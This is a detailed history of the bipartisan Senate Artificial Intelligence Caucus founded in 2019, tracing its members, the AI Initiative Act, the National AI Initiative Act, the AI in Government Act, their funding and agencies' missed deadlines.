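# The Founding of the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus by Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman

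## How the caucus began and what it set out to do

Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, founded the Senate Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus in early 2019 as a bipartisan group of United States senators interested in AI. They wanted senators and their staff to hear from experts on the technology, and they wanted Congress to legislate on it. The caucus started with six members. In January 2021, Portman told Nextgov that eight AI bills had become law in 2020 (*New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus*, 2021), though it is harder to say how much the caucus did to bring those laws about.

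### What a Senate caucus can do

A caucus of this kind is an informal club, unlike a party caucus, which includes all of a party's senators. A few senators agree to form one, choose chairs, invite speakers and recruit colleagues. The caucus cannot subpoena witnesses, amend bills or report bills to the full Senate. Those powers belong to committees, each of which covers its own subjects. Senators in a caucus can still do this work as bill sponsors and committee members.

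"Caucus bill" is a loose term, because an individual senator has to introduce each bill and find a way to get it through Congress. The Senate AI Caucus's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, counts 15 bills that have become law since 2019 as the caucus's own. A Senate aide told Nextgov that work on AI bills took "hundreds of hours" in 2020 alone, some of it spent negotiating with the House Science Committee. Most of the measures passed as part of the yearly defence bill or a huge spending and pandemic relief package, a practice the aide called partly a "symptom of gridlock".

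A caucus leader's sponsorship does not guarantee that a bill will become law. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, Portman (2023) recalled a bill that he and Gary Peters, another founding member, had written to help people trace and expose faked video. The Senate's homeland security committee approved it twice, but it was still not law when Portman wrote the statement after leaving the Senate.

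Funding is a further difficulty because Congress normally spends money in two steps. First, an authorization law permits a programme and sets a spending level for it. Then a separate appropriation law, written by a different committee, provides the money. A programme authorized at a billion dollars can therefore receive far less, or nothing. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, is an authorization law.

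Even people close to the subject blur the difference between authorizing money and providing it. Heinrich and Portman's main bill of 2019, the AI Initiative Act, would have authorized $2.2 billion over five years. Heinrich's staff wrote in *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill* that it would "provide" that sum. Nextgov later reported that the enacted version "funds billions". That version authorized the money, but the funding still depended on later appropriations.

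### Washington in February 2019

The caucus appeared in public on 11 February 2019, the same day President Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative. *Executive Order 13859* (2019) set out five principles and six objectives, and assigned a committee of senior science officials to coordinate them. Agencies that fund research were to prioritise AI in their budgets. All agencies were to review their data and software models to see what outside researchers might use. Others had to favour AI when allocating time on powerful computers, or work out how the country should protect its technology from rivals.

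The order came with no new money. Trump made it "subject to the availability of appropriations", and a research agency had only to name, within 90 days of receiving its yearly funds, the programmes to which the AI priority would apply and estimate what it would spend on them. An agency could meet that requirement by counting funds it already had. The order also defined "artificial intelligence" as the full extent of federal investments in AI, without explaining what the technology is.

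Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding guidance to agencies, 180 days to write a memorandum to inform their regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI. The memorandum also had to protect civil liberties and privacy, and consider how to reduce barriers to using AI. The White House had therefore begun to consider rules for private industry, and leaned towards fewer of them, before the Senate caucus had met the press.

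Heinrich responded the same day. In the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), he welcomed the promise of more research and a workforce prepared for the changes AI would bring, and announced that he and Portman were forming a bipartisan AI caucus. This is the earliest announcement of the group, a month before the date most accounts give.

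The House of Representatives already had an AI caucus, which John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, had launched in 2017 with five other named members, though the Office of Congressman John Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress* traces the group to 2015. House caucuses register again with each new Congress, which may explain the two dates. The caucus's purpose was mainly educational. A senior IBM executive attended its first briefing, in June 2017, and Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) described its lack of a clear legislative agenda as unusual for a caucus. The members' motto was "Educate then Legislate", which Olson repeated in the Office of Congressman Pete Olson's *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*.

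Before the Senate had its own AI caucus, it had no standing group devoted to the subject. Senators had, however, introduced the AI in Government Act, on federal agencies' own use of AI, in 2018. A Senate aide therefore slightly overstated the case in telling Nextgov in 2021 that the Senate had "not played in this space" before the caucus.

### The launch

Heinrich officially announced the caucus on the afternoon of Tuesday 12 March 2019, at a hearing of the Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), lists four senators present, three of whom were founding members of the caucus. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, chaired the hearing, and Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.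 Heinrich began his turn for questions by saying he was pleased to announce that "this week we are officially launching" the caucus. He named Portman, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Cory Gardner of Colorado, and "our Chair and Ranking Member" as his partners.

The press announcement followed on Wednesday 13 March. Heinrich's staff also posted a video of his remarks that day, titled *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019). This is why Aviation Week's *Two U.S. Senators Create Artificial Intelligence Caucus* dates the founding to the 13th. The caucus had six members, three from each party, and their committee seats gave them more influence over AI than the caucus could.

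| Senator | Party and state | Committee seats in March 2019 that bore on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Heinrich | Democrat, New Mexico | Armed Services; Intelligence |
| Rob Portman | Republican, Ohio | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (chair of its investigations subcommittee) |
| Brian Schatz | Democrat, Hawaii | Commerce, Science, and Transportation; Appropriations |
| Cory Gardner | Republican, Colorado | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
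| Gary Peters | Democrat, Michigan | Armed Services (ranking member on emerging threats); Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Joni Ernst | Republican, Iowa | Armed Services (chair of the emerging threats subcommittee) |

Half the founding members sat on Armed Services, which writes the Senate's version of the NDAA, the one large bill Congress passes nearly every year. Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs oversees how federal agencies operate, including how they buy and use technology. The Commerce committee handles much of civilian science policy. Only Schatz sat on Appropriations, which controls funding.

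The rest of the hearing suggests how much senators could learn from experts. Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, showed them a photograph of a panda that an image classifier had labelled correctly. After researchers added a faint layer of digital noise, invisible to a person, the same system identified the animal as a gibbon with high certainty. In his second example, a small sticker on a stop sign made a trained system read it as a speed limit sign. Highnam's point was that such systems fail in ways their builders do not expect, which can be dangerous when one is steering a vehicle.

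Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the senators that the department had counted 511 projects with AI as their main focus in fiscal year 2018. He could not yet say whether they served a common purpose. Heinrich pressed him on whether the military services were coordinating with the centre, as required, on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year. Shanahan replied that this was "not fully in place yet", and Heinrich said that everything starts with "knowing what we're doing". Heinrich and Portman soon proposed similar coordination for AI research across the government.

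A committee seat lets a senator put such questions to officials in public and on the record. Heinrich did so again three weeks later, on 4 April, when he questioned the Air Force secretary, Heather Wilson. *Heinrich Questions Top Air Force Leadership About Artificial Intelligence Workforce Needs* (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, 2019) reports that she expected a significant shortage of data scientists and analysts over the next couple of decades.

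### The stated agenda

The caucus's first task was to connect members of Congress and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch, according to a report by MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, on the press release of 13 March. The founders also meant the group to complement Trump's initiative. Their policy aim, stated in a single sentence that is still on the caucus's web page, was to develop "smart policy that balances AI's risks and rewards" to keep the US economy competitive, while maintaining "important ethical standards".

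The caucus's work connecting senators with experts is the hardest part of its agenda for outsiders to follow. The Senate AI Caucus page describes regular conversations with members and staff but lists no briefings, speakers or dates. One publicly documented event was a robotics showcase for members and their staff in April 2024, which Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted. Other events are easy to credit to the caucus by mistake. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, hosted *Assessing the AI Agenda*, where staff from the House and Senate caucuses discussed pending proposals. The three closed briefings for senators in the summer of 2023 came from a separate group led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to which Heinrich also belonged, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*.

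In the sentence on policy, competitiveness is the goal, balancing risks against rewards is the way to reach it, and ethics is a condition to respect along the way. Those priorities suited the mood of the hearing, where Ernst opened by warning of China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In February, Heinrich had spoken slightly more broadly of "ethical, safety, and privacy standards". The shorter sentence that became the group's motto omits safety and privacy, perhaps only for brevity.

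The founders gave similar reasons for starting the caucus. Heinrich, who trained as an engineer and represents a state with large national laboratories, wrote in February that he valued emerging technologies but was "also mindful of the challenges they present". Portman called AI "a mix of promise and pitfall" in the press release and said policymakers had to be "clear-eyed about its potential". Years later, Portman told Bloomberg Government that Heinrich used to talk to him about subjects like AI during votes on the Senate floor, and that he had enjoyed the break from partisanship.

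Portman gave his fullest explanation of why they founded the caucus in December 2023. He wrote that he and Heinrich had seen a need for "in-house expertise and leadership in the Senate" because a Congress that did not understand AI risked letting other countries build it first. He feared for democratic accountability as well as competitiveness. Portman was looking back and had a legislative record to defend, but his account fits what both senators said in 2019.

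### What the agenda left open

The founders did not say which ethical standards they had in mind or who would enforce them. At the launch hearing, Peters asked whether the Pentagon consulted philosophers and ethicists as well as engineers. Highnam cited an ethics panel at a DARPA conference the week before and research on biased data. Neither man cited a law in the exchange. The founders also left the question of jobs open. Heinrich had mentioned the workforce in February, but almost two years later Portman was still telling Nextgov that Congress "should begin to tackle" the future of work.

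The largest omission from the caucus's stated agenda was a position on whether to regulate the companies that build AI. Senators who wanted strict rules and senators who wanted none could both support "balancing risks and rewards", which probably made it easier to recruit from both parties. Portman said in 2021 that there was "no Republican or Democratic position on AI", a claim that is easier to make about research funding and staff training than about legal duties for technology firms.

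In practice, the members legislated where they already agreed. Portman wrote in 2023 that the laws passed while he was co-chair promoted federal investment in research and set rules for the government's own use of AI "rather than the private sector's". He said this was because the technology was new and Congress first had to lay groundwork. The caucus had left the question of new regulatory powers alone, but by then Portman opposed a single regulator for all of AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He thought that anyone who proposed new powers should first show where the existing ones fell short.

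## The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and what became of it

Heinrich, Portman and Schatz introduced the AI Initiative Act (S. 1558) on 21 May 2019, ten weeks after the caucus launch. Defense Daily, a trade publication, called it the first legislation to come out of the new caucus. The bill would have organised and expanded federal AI research without placing any duties on companies. The Senate never voted on it as a separate bill, but nineteen months after its introduction, Congress enacted a law with the same purpose and a similar name that authorised almost three times as much money. Heinrich's office calls that law a modified version of his bill, but this is only partly right.

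### What the bill would have set up

The sponsors wrote that several groups of officials were already working on related AI tasks and that the reporting lines between them could be simpler. To address this, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019) proposed a single national research initiative under the president.

The daily work would have fallen to a National AI Coordination Office in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its staff would have supported outside advisers, answered questions from universities, companies and states, and helped agencies and companies use new research. The office would have had no budget of its own, so agencies would have shared the cost. The White House science director would have had 90 days to tell Congress whether that arrangement was adequate.

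An interagency committee would have sat above the office, with members from nine named bodies, including the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health. Four officials would have chaired it together: the energy secretary, the White House science director, and the heads of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The committee would have had one year to write a five-year strategic plan, and would have had to write a second plan six years after enactment.

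The NSF director would also have appointed an advisory committee of outside experts, with no more than half representing the AI industry. The committee would have reported to Congress every four years on the initiative's progress, its balance of funding, and whether it dealt adequately with ethical, legal, environmental and workforce concerns.

The sponsors also wanted a study of the AI workforce. Within 60 days, the coordination office would have sought a contract with a federally funded research centre to find out how the country could train a larger and more diverse group of AI specialists. The study would not have covered people whose jobs AI might replace.

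Most of the research fell to three agencies:

- **NIST** would have developed measurements and standards to advance commercial AI, modernised the infrastructure for benchmarking, and met outside experts on subjects such as cybersecurity and whether people can explain an algorithm's results.
- **NSF** would have funded research and teaching from primary school to career retraining. It could also have paid for up to five research and education centres, at least one of them focused on schools and at least one at a college serving minority students.
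- **The Energy Department** would have run its own research programme, built computing facilities and, where practicable, opened them to academic and private researchers. It could have funded up to five more centres.

The bill devoted a few lines each to safety, bias and forecasting. The president was to support "efforts to create metrics to assess safety, security, and reliability" and work on identifying and minimising bias in data and algorithms. NSF was to keep supporting research that forecast AI's future capabilities, and the advisers were to assess the technology's current state and direction. The bill provided no separate money for any of these tasks and gave no official the power to stop the use of an unsafe system.

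### Where the $2.2 billion came from

The headline figure is the sum of three sets of yearly payments for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. A House bill, the Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research (GrAITR) Act, covered the same years and much the same programmes. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, and Tom Reed, a New York Republican, had introduced it on 10 April 2019. The American Institute of Physics compared the two bills on its page tracking the Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*.

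| Recipient | GrAITR Act, per year | AI Initiative Act, per year | AI Initiative Act, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | $225 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| NIST | $90 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| NSF centres, if all five opened | $50 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Total | $365 million | $440 million | $2.2 billion |

The $2.2 billion was a maximum, because the senators allowed "up to" five NSF centres at $20 million a year each. With three centres, the total would have been $2 billion. They gave no figure for the coordination office, the workforce study or NSF's wider AI research.

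Large parts of S. 1558 repeat the U.S. House of Representatives' *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act* (2019) almost line for line, including the passages on safety metrics, bias and forecasting. The senators added the limit on industry advisers, the workforce study, the centre at a minority-serving college and the White House science director as a co-chair. They also dropped a clause that would have let a private company apply for an NSF centre by itself, so a for-profit firm could take part only with a university, a nonprofit or a government body.

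Lipinski and Reed published six weeks before the senators. The gap is short enough that staff in the two chambers may have shared a draft, so the dates alone do not prove that the senators copied the House bill.

### The case for the bill, and its critics

The sponsors argued for the bill mainly by pointing to competition with China. Heinrich told reporters on a call that China's rise in AI endangered the ethical adoption of the technology around the world, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Propose $2.2 Billion to Advance AI Over the Next Five Years* (2019). In a later statement from his Senate office, he cited China's use of AI and mass surveillance against the Uighur minority as an example. He argued that if the United States left AI development to other countries, principles of ethics, safety and privacy would be at risk everywhere.

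Portman said China was engaged in "a full court press" to end American dominance in AI, and that the bill would produce technology that "prioritizes American values". But a research lead does not by itself stop other governments from buying or building surveillance systems. The bill came closest to addressing this in a line on NIST's work with international standards bodies, which was intended to secure American leadership in those bodies.

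Heinrich argued for targeted investment in basic research and skills, telling reporters, "We will never compete with China from a federal spending level."

The most specific criticism was of how the money was divided. In *A Critical Look at The US Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, the industry analyst Adrian Bowles calculated that the Energy Department would receive 68% of the total, which he called "shocking". He pointed out that the sponsors had not explained this share in the bill, and he would have preferred the interagency committee to recommend allocations as needs became clear. His percentage is correct, but he mistakenly described the $2.2 billion as a ten-year sum.

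The duty to build computing hardware and give others access to it may partly explain the Energy Department's share. Local interest may be another reason. The sponsors reserved at least one of the department's centres for a national security laboratory of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, and two of the agency's three such laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, have their main sites in Heinrich's state.

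Chip makers backed the bill but wanted more research on hardware, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Applauds Effort to Establish National Strategy for AI* (2019). The association said the industry spent $39 billion on research in 2018, nearly 90 times the annual amount the senators proposed.

Julianne Tveten, writing from the left in People's World's *U.S. artificial intelligence strategy*, objected that AI legislation of this sort was a gift to technology companies. She noted that Microsoft, IBM and the Internet Association, a lobby group, had praised the bill. She had a point, since NIST's standards were meant to help commercial development, but most of the money was for public agencies and research centres, and the bill did not loosen existing rules on companies.

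### From a stalled bill to the defence bill

S. 1558 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where two founding members of the caucus, Schatz and Gardner, had seats. LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, a bill tracker, lists the referral as the bill's last action, which means the committee never reported it to the full Senate.

Heinrich then filed the whole text of S. 1558 as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, with Portman and Schatz as cosponsors. Any senator can file an amendment, but most never reach a vote, and this one apparently didn't either. Congress passed that year's defence bill without it.

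Heinrich had more success with a military measure. The Armed Services Committee, on which he sat, adopted his amendment to create a career track for computer scientists in the armed forces, according to his office's *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich Highlights FY20 National Defense Authorization Act*. The amendment fell within the committee's jurisdiction, whereas the AI Initiative Act dealt mostly with civilian science.

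The version that became law started in the House. On 12 March 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Lipinski and Olson, the co-founder of the House AI caucus, cosponsored it. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, then offered an amendment based on H.R. 6216 when the House Armed Services Committee worked on the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Applaud Passage* (2020).

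In July 2020, the House passed its defence bill, which included the AI measure. The Senate's version contained no equivalent, and the Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists, was unsure whether the measure would survive negotiations between the chambers. It survived with modest changes. According to CRA's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Inches Closer to Passage* (2020), the negotiators brought in more agencies, softened a rule on ethics statements and removed some language on voluntary standards.

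Both chambers approved the resulting defence bill in December, the House by 335 to 78 and the Senate by 84 to 13, according to the *Legislative Roundup* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Trump vetoed it for reasons unrelated to AI research. He wanted Congress to repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post, and he objected to provisions on renaming military bases. The House overrode the veto on 28 December by 322 to 87. The Senate followed on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13, and the AI measure became law as Division E of the NDAA.

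### How much of the bill became law

The table compares the Heinrich and Portman bill with the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) and the enacted text, the U.S. Congress' *National AI Initiative Act* (2021).

| Provision | S. 1558 (May 2019) | H.R. 6216 (March 2020) | Division E (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House office | National AI Coordination Office | National AI Initiative Office | Same as H.R. 6216 |
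| Interagency committee chairs | Energy, NIST, NSF and the White House science director, jointly | White House science director, with NIST, NSF or Energy in yearly rotation | Same as H.R. 6216, but Commerce replaces NIST |
| Strategic plan | Within 1 year; another after 6 years | Within 2 years; updates at least every 3 years | Same as H.R. 6216 |
| Advisory committee | NSF director appoints; at most half from industry | Energy secretary appoints; no industry limit | Commerce secretary appoints; no industry limit; new subcommittee on law enforcement |
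| Workforce study | How to train more AI specialists | AI's effects on workers in all sectors | Same as H.R. 6216 |
| NIST's main task | Standards for commercial AI | Voluntary risk management framework within 2 years | Same as H.R. 6216, plus standards for bias testing |
| Research centres | Up to 5 from NSF and 5 from Energy | Network of institutes, with no fixed number | Same as H.R. 6216 |
| Ethics statements in grant proposals | Not required | Required within 18 months | NSF and Energy only report on options |
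| End date | None | None | 10 years after enactment |
| Energy, five years | $1.5 billion | $1.15 billion | $1.15 billion |
| NIST, five years | $200 million | $391 million | $391 million |
| NSF, five years | $500 million, centres only | $4.8 billion, all AI research and education | $4.8 billion, all AI research and education |
| Weather and ocean agency (NOAA) | None | None | $10 million, for one year |
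| Total | $2.2 billion | $6.34 billion | $6.35 billion |

Heinrich's own press releases, including *Heinrich, Schumer, Rounds, Young to Host Press Conference*, describe this law as a "modified version" of the AI Initiative Act. That description is accurate for the overall structure, since both texts have a White House office, a committee of agencies, a strategic plan, outside advisers and programmes at the same three agencies. However, the GrAITR Act had the same structure as Heinrich and Portman's bill, and Congress had used a similar one for quantum research in December 2018.

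The claim is weak as a description of the text. Congress took its definition of AI word for word from H.R. 6216, and the law's yearly sums for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department match that bill in all five years. The law uses none of the sums in S. 1558. Where it shares the senators' wording, as in the coordinating office's duties, the same phrases usually appear in the GrAITR Act as well. Lipinski sponsored that bill and cosponsored H.R. 6216, so the phrases are at least as likely to have reached the law through him as through the senators.

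Two of the senators' additions to the GrAITR Act have counterparts in the law. The White House science director co-chairs the interagency committee, and the law includes a workforce study, though it addresses a different question. The law omits the limit on industry advisers. It is more accurate to call the law a modified version of H.R. 6216, and S. 1558 an earlier related bill.

Contemporary accounts differ on who deserves credit for the law. Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021) cited S. 1558 and H.R. 6216 as earlier legislation whose concepts the law built on. Johnson and Lucas thanked the Senate's Commerce and Armed Services committees but did not name Heinrich, Portman or their caucus. The Computing Research Association saw the law as the product of more than two years' work on its community's research roadmap.

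The wording also cannot be used to tell who kept the measure from being dropped in the negotiations. A Senate aide told Nextgov that the caucus "really worked hand-in-hand" with the House Science Committee over many months. This account is plausible because senators had to accept a House measure that was not in their own defence bill. The section on a task force on shared computing for researchers is more clearly linked to the founders, because it came from a separate bill that Portman had helped write.

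The provisions on safety and bias grew considerably between S. 1558 and the law. Congress told NIST to support technical standards for testing AI systems for bias, and to develop a voluntary framework for managing their risks. H.R. 6216 kept the line on forecasting nearly intact, but the final law omits it. The advisers must instead follow "progress toward artificial general intelligence", a term that usually means AI able to match people at most intellectual work.

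The increase from $2.2 billion to $6.35 billion was smaller than it looks, because the $4.8 billion for NSF covers all of the agency's AI research and education, and the senators had given no figure for most of that work. The Energy Department's sum fell, and its share of the total dropped from 68% to 18%, which removed the imbalance that Bowles had criticised.

### Money and institutions after 2021

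The Batch's *U.S. New Year's Resolutions for AI*, a newsletter item from the weeks after enactment, warned that some of the Act's programmes, such as NSF's research institutes, would need money that Congress had not yet appropriated. Russell Wald, a policy director at Stanford University, told the newsletter he was optimistic that the money would come.

Congress funds AI work at NSF, NIST and the Energy Department through their ordinary budgets, where it competes for money with the agencies' other work, so no single appropriation corresponds to the $6.35 billion. To make the spending easier to see, the Act requires the interagency committee to send Congress a yearly summary of the initiative's budget, broken down by department.

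The Trump administration announced the National AI Initiative Office in its last days, in January 2021. NIST published its risk management framework in January 2023, within weeks of the two-year deadline. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, released the workforce study in November 2024, nearly two years after it was due.

The Act authorized specific sums only through fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The initiative itself expires on 1 January 2031 under the Act's sunset clause, unless Congress extends it.

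## The AI in Government Act and how agencies carried it out

The AI in Government Act, which covers federal agencies' own use of AI, became law on 27 December 2020, five days before the National AI Initiative Act. It required OMB to write guidance for agencies, and agencies to publish plans for following it. The act also gave a legal basis to an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the government. Four founding members of the caucus sponsored the Senate bill, but three of them had introduced it once before the caucus existed. Officials missed all of the act's early deadlines.

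### Whose bill it was

Schatz, Gardner, Portman and Kamala Harris, a California Democrat, introduced the first version of the act in September 2018, six months before the caucus launch, but the Senate never voted on it. The sponsors wanted to give agencies resources for AI and have them include AI in their data planning, according to FedScoop's *Senators introduce the 'Artificial Intelligence in Government Act'*. Ripon Advance's *Gardner introduces bipartisan bill to promote federal use of artificial intelligence* gives the bill's number as S. 3502 and quotes Gardner's hope that it would bring agencies and industry together to discuss adopting the technology.

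The same four senators tried again on 8 May 2019 with S. 1363. Peters joined them, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, signed on later. LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019) lists six sponsors, and Heinrich is not among them. The trade press does not seem to have regarded the bill as a caucus bill, since Defense Daily called the later AI Initiative Act the first caucus legislation.

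The sponsors stressed different things. Schatz told MeriTalk that the country could not lead in AI "if our own government isn't making the most of it". Harris warned of racial and gender bias. Portman wanted a government that understood both "the benefits and pitfalls" of the technology.

The bill had wide support. R Street Institute's *Schatz, Gardner Introduce Legislation To Improve Federal Government's Use Of Artificial Intelligence* lists its early backers, including Microsoft, Intel, two technology trade groups, several think tanks, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Facebook and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers backed the 2019 version. Some of these companies had a commercial interest, because agencies that adopt AI usually have to buy some of it.

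### How the text changed

The Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the bill on 6 November 2019, after replacing its whole text. On a technology law blog, Samp and Phillips (2019) traced the new version to an amendment by Portman and Peters, the committee's senior Democrat. The table compares both Senate versions, from the U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2019), with the final law as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*AI in Government Act of 2020*, 2020).

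| Provision | As introduced (May 2019) | Senate committee (November 2019) | Final law (December 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center of Excellence | An "office" in GSA | An "office" in GSA | A "program" in GSA, with borrowed staff where practicable |
| Center's end date | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 5 years |
| Center's account to Congress | Yearly report | Yearly briefing | None |
| Advisory board | 17 members | None | None |
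| OMB guidance | No deadline | Within 270 days, after public comment on a draft | Same as committee |
| Agency plans | Governance plans, with public hearings and online comment | Plans from agencies that use or expect to use AI | A plan, or a written statement that the agency does not use or expect to use AI |
| What to protect while removing barriers to AI | Civil liberties, privacy, civil rights | The same, plus economic and national security | The committee's list without privacy |
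| Federal job category for AI | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 18 months |

Portman and Peters removed most of the ways for people outside government to take part. They dropped the advisory board, which the OMB director would have chaired, with eight members from federal agencies and eight from outside government. Four of the outside members would have come from industry, two from universities, and two from groups working on civil liberties, privacy and civil rights. The senators also dropped the public hearings on each agency's plan and the Center's duty to study the legal and ethical problems of government AI. In exchange, the public could comment on OMB's draft guidance. Critics therefore had one chance to influence the rules for the whole government, but no formal say in how a particular agency applied them.

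The sponsors' publicity did not reflect these changes. In December 2020, Senator Brian Schatz's office still promised an advisory board in *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use*, 13 months after the committee had deleted the board from the bill.

The later changes came through the House. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House AI caucus, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, had introduced a companion bill, H.R. 2575. No member spoke against it, and the House passed an amended version on 14 September 2020 under a procedure for uncontroversial bills that requires a two-thirds majority. The Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) shows that this version already had the main features of the final law, including the five-year "program" and the shorter list of protections.

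The House weakened the Center. The committee's text would have let GSA hire temporary staff for it and required GSA to brief Congress every year. The House told GSA to rely on its existing staff and on people lent by other agencies, and dropped the briefing. Congress later passed the measure as part of a huge spending package, but the Act does not specify funding for the Center or for the other tasks it assigns.

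The word "privacy" does not appear in the final Act. Section 4(a)(2) of the committee's version would have required OMB to promote AI while protecting "civil liberties, privacy, civil rights, and economic and national security". Section 104(a)(2) of the law has the same list without privacy. In the House debate, nobody explained the omission, and McNerney told colleagues that agencies' plans "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations", although the text before them did not mention privacy.

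Removing the word "privacy" probably had little practical effect. "Civil liberties" can include much of what "privacy" means, and the E-Government Act of 2002 already required agencies to assess the privacy effects of their systems. In December 2022, Congress also directed OMB to consider a presidential order on trustworthy AI, among other things, when writing the guidance, and required it to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy. Still, the senators had included the word in both of their versions, and without it agencies no longer had a direct instruction on privacy in the act itself.

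Other House changes made the Act stricter. They required OMB to say which officials were responsible for AI, recommend policies for identifying the data used to train algorithms, and give agencies a template for their plans. They also required agencies without AI to say so in writing.

S. 1363 never left the Senate calendar, so the law's final wording came from the House, as it did with the National AI Initiative Act. But the senators have a much better claim to the text of this law, because most of its structure and many of its sentences match the version that Portman and Peters had put through committee ten months before the House vote.

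Several offices later claimed credit for the Act. A statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee calls it "a Portman-Peters provision". *Peters bill to help improve federal workforces understanding of artificial intelligence*, from Senator Gary Peters' office, uses almost the same sentence but calls it "a Peters provision". Schatz had led the bill from the start, so a fair account would credit him and his first cosponsors with the idea and Portman and Peters with most of the wording, though none of them needed a caucus to do this work.

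### The missed deadlines

The Act assigned most of its early work to OMB and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM had to create or update an "occupational series", the job category agencies use to classify and recruit staff, and estimate how many AI workers each agency had and would need.

| Duty | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OPM's plan for the AI job category | 26 April 2021 | No public sign of it by November 2022 |
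| OMB's draft guidance | 25 June 2021 | In May 2023, the White House promised a draft for that summer |
| OMB's final guidance | 23 September 2021 | March 2024 |
| Agencies' plans | 22 March 2022, had OMB been on time | September 2024 for most large agencies |
| OPM's job category and staffing estimates | 27 June 2022 | Job category still missing in late 2023 |

Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made the first systematic check of whether officials had carried out the Act in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They also examined Trump's orders of February 2019, on American leadership in AI, and December 2020, on trustworthy AI in government. They broke the three texts into 45 requirements, then searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that officials had met each one.

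They reported that they could verify fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements. Their detailed counts give a lower figure of 12 requirements met, or 27%. Another 7 were clearly missed, and they could not determine whether the remaining 26 were met.

The AI in Government Act accounted for only six of the requirements. Officials had met one and missed four, which were the only ones in the Act with deadlines. They left no clear evidence of whether they had met the sixth. The Act's failure rate was 67%, compared with 13% for the trustworthy AI order and 4% for the leadership order.

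The same study's much-quoted figure, that 88% of agencies failed to publish AI plans, refers to the leadership order, not this Act. The order called for agencies with regulatory powers to explain how they would approach AI in the industries they oversee. Lawrence and colleagues found such plans at 5 of 41 agencies. The Energy Department answered "None" to every question in its plan.

The Act had only six requirements, so the percentages for it look more precise than they are. OPM was responsible for two of the four failures, and OMB caused the other two by not issuing the guidance that agencies needed to write their plans. The researchers could see only public documents, so they might have missed a plan that OPM sent to Congress, but OMB's guidance and the agencies' plans had to be public.

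The Act had little to do with the one success, the creation of GSA's AI Center of Excellence. GSA had set up the Center in the autumn of 2019, more than a year before the Act passed, and supporters in the House spoke of "codifying" it. Lawrence and colleagues cite an article from August 2020 as evidence that the Center existed. They could not determine whether GSA had carried out the duties that Congress gave the Center, the only requirement they left unsettled.

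Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They suggested that agencies may have seen the requirements as "unfunded mandates", which fairly describes the Act, since it created work without naming any money for it. Vagueness explains less in the Act's case, because the Act told the OMB director to issue a memorandum by a specific date, whereas the leadership order left agencies unsure whether it applied to them.

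The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in December 2023. It counted about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI across the government, but OMB still had not issued its guidance on buying and using the technology. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

### The guidance of 2024 and 2025

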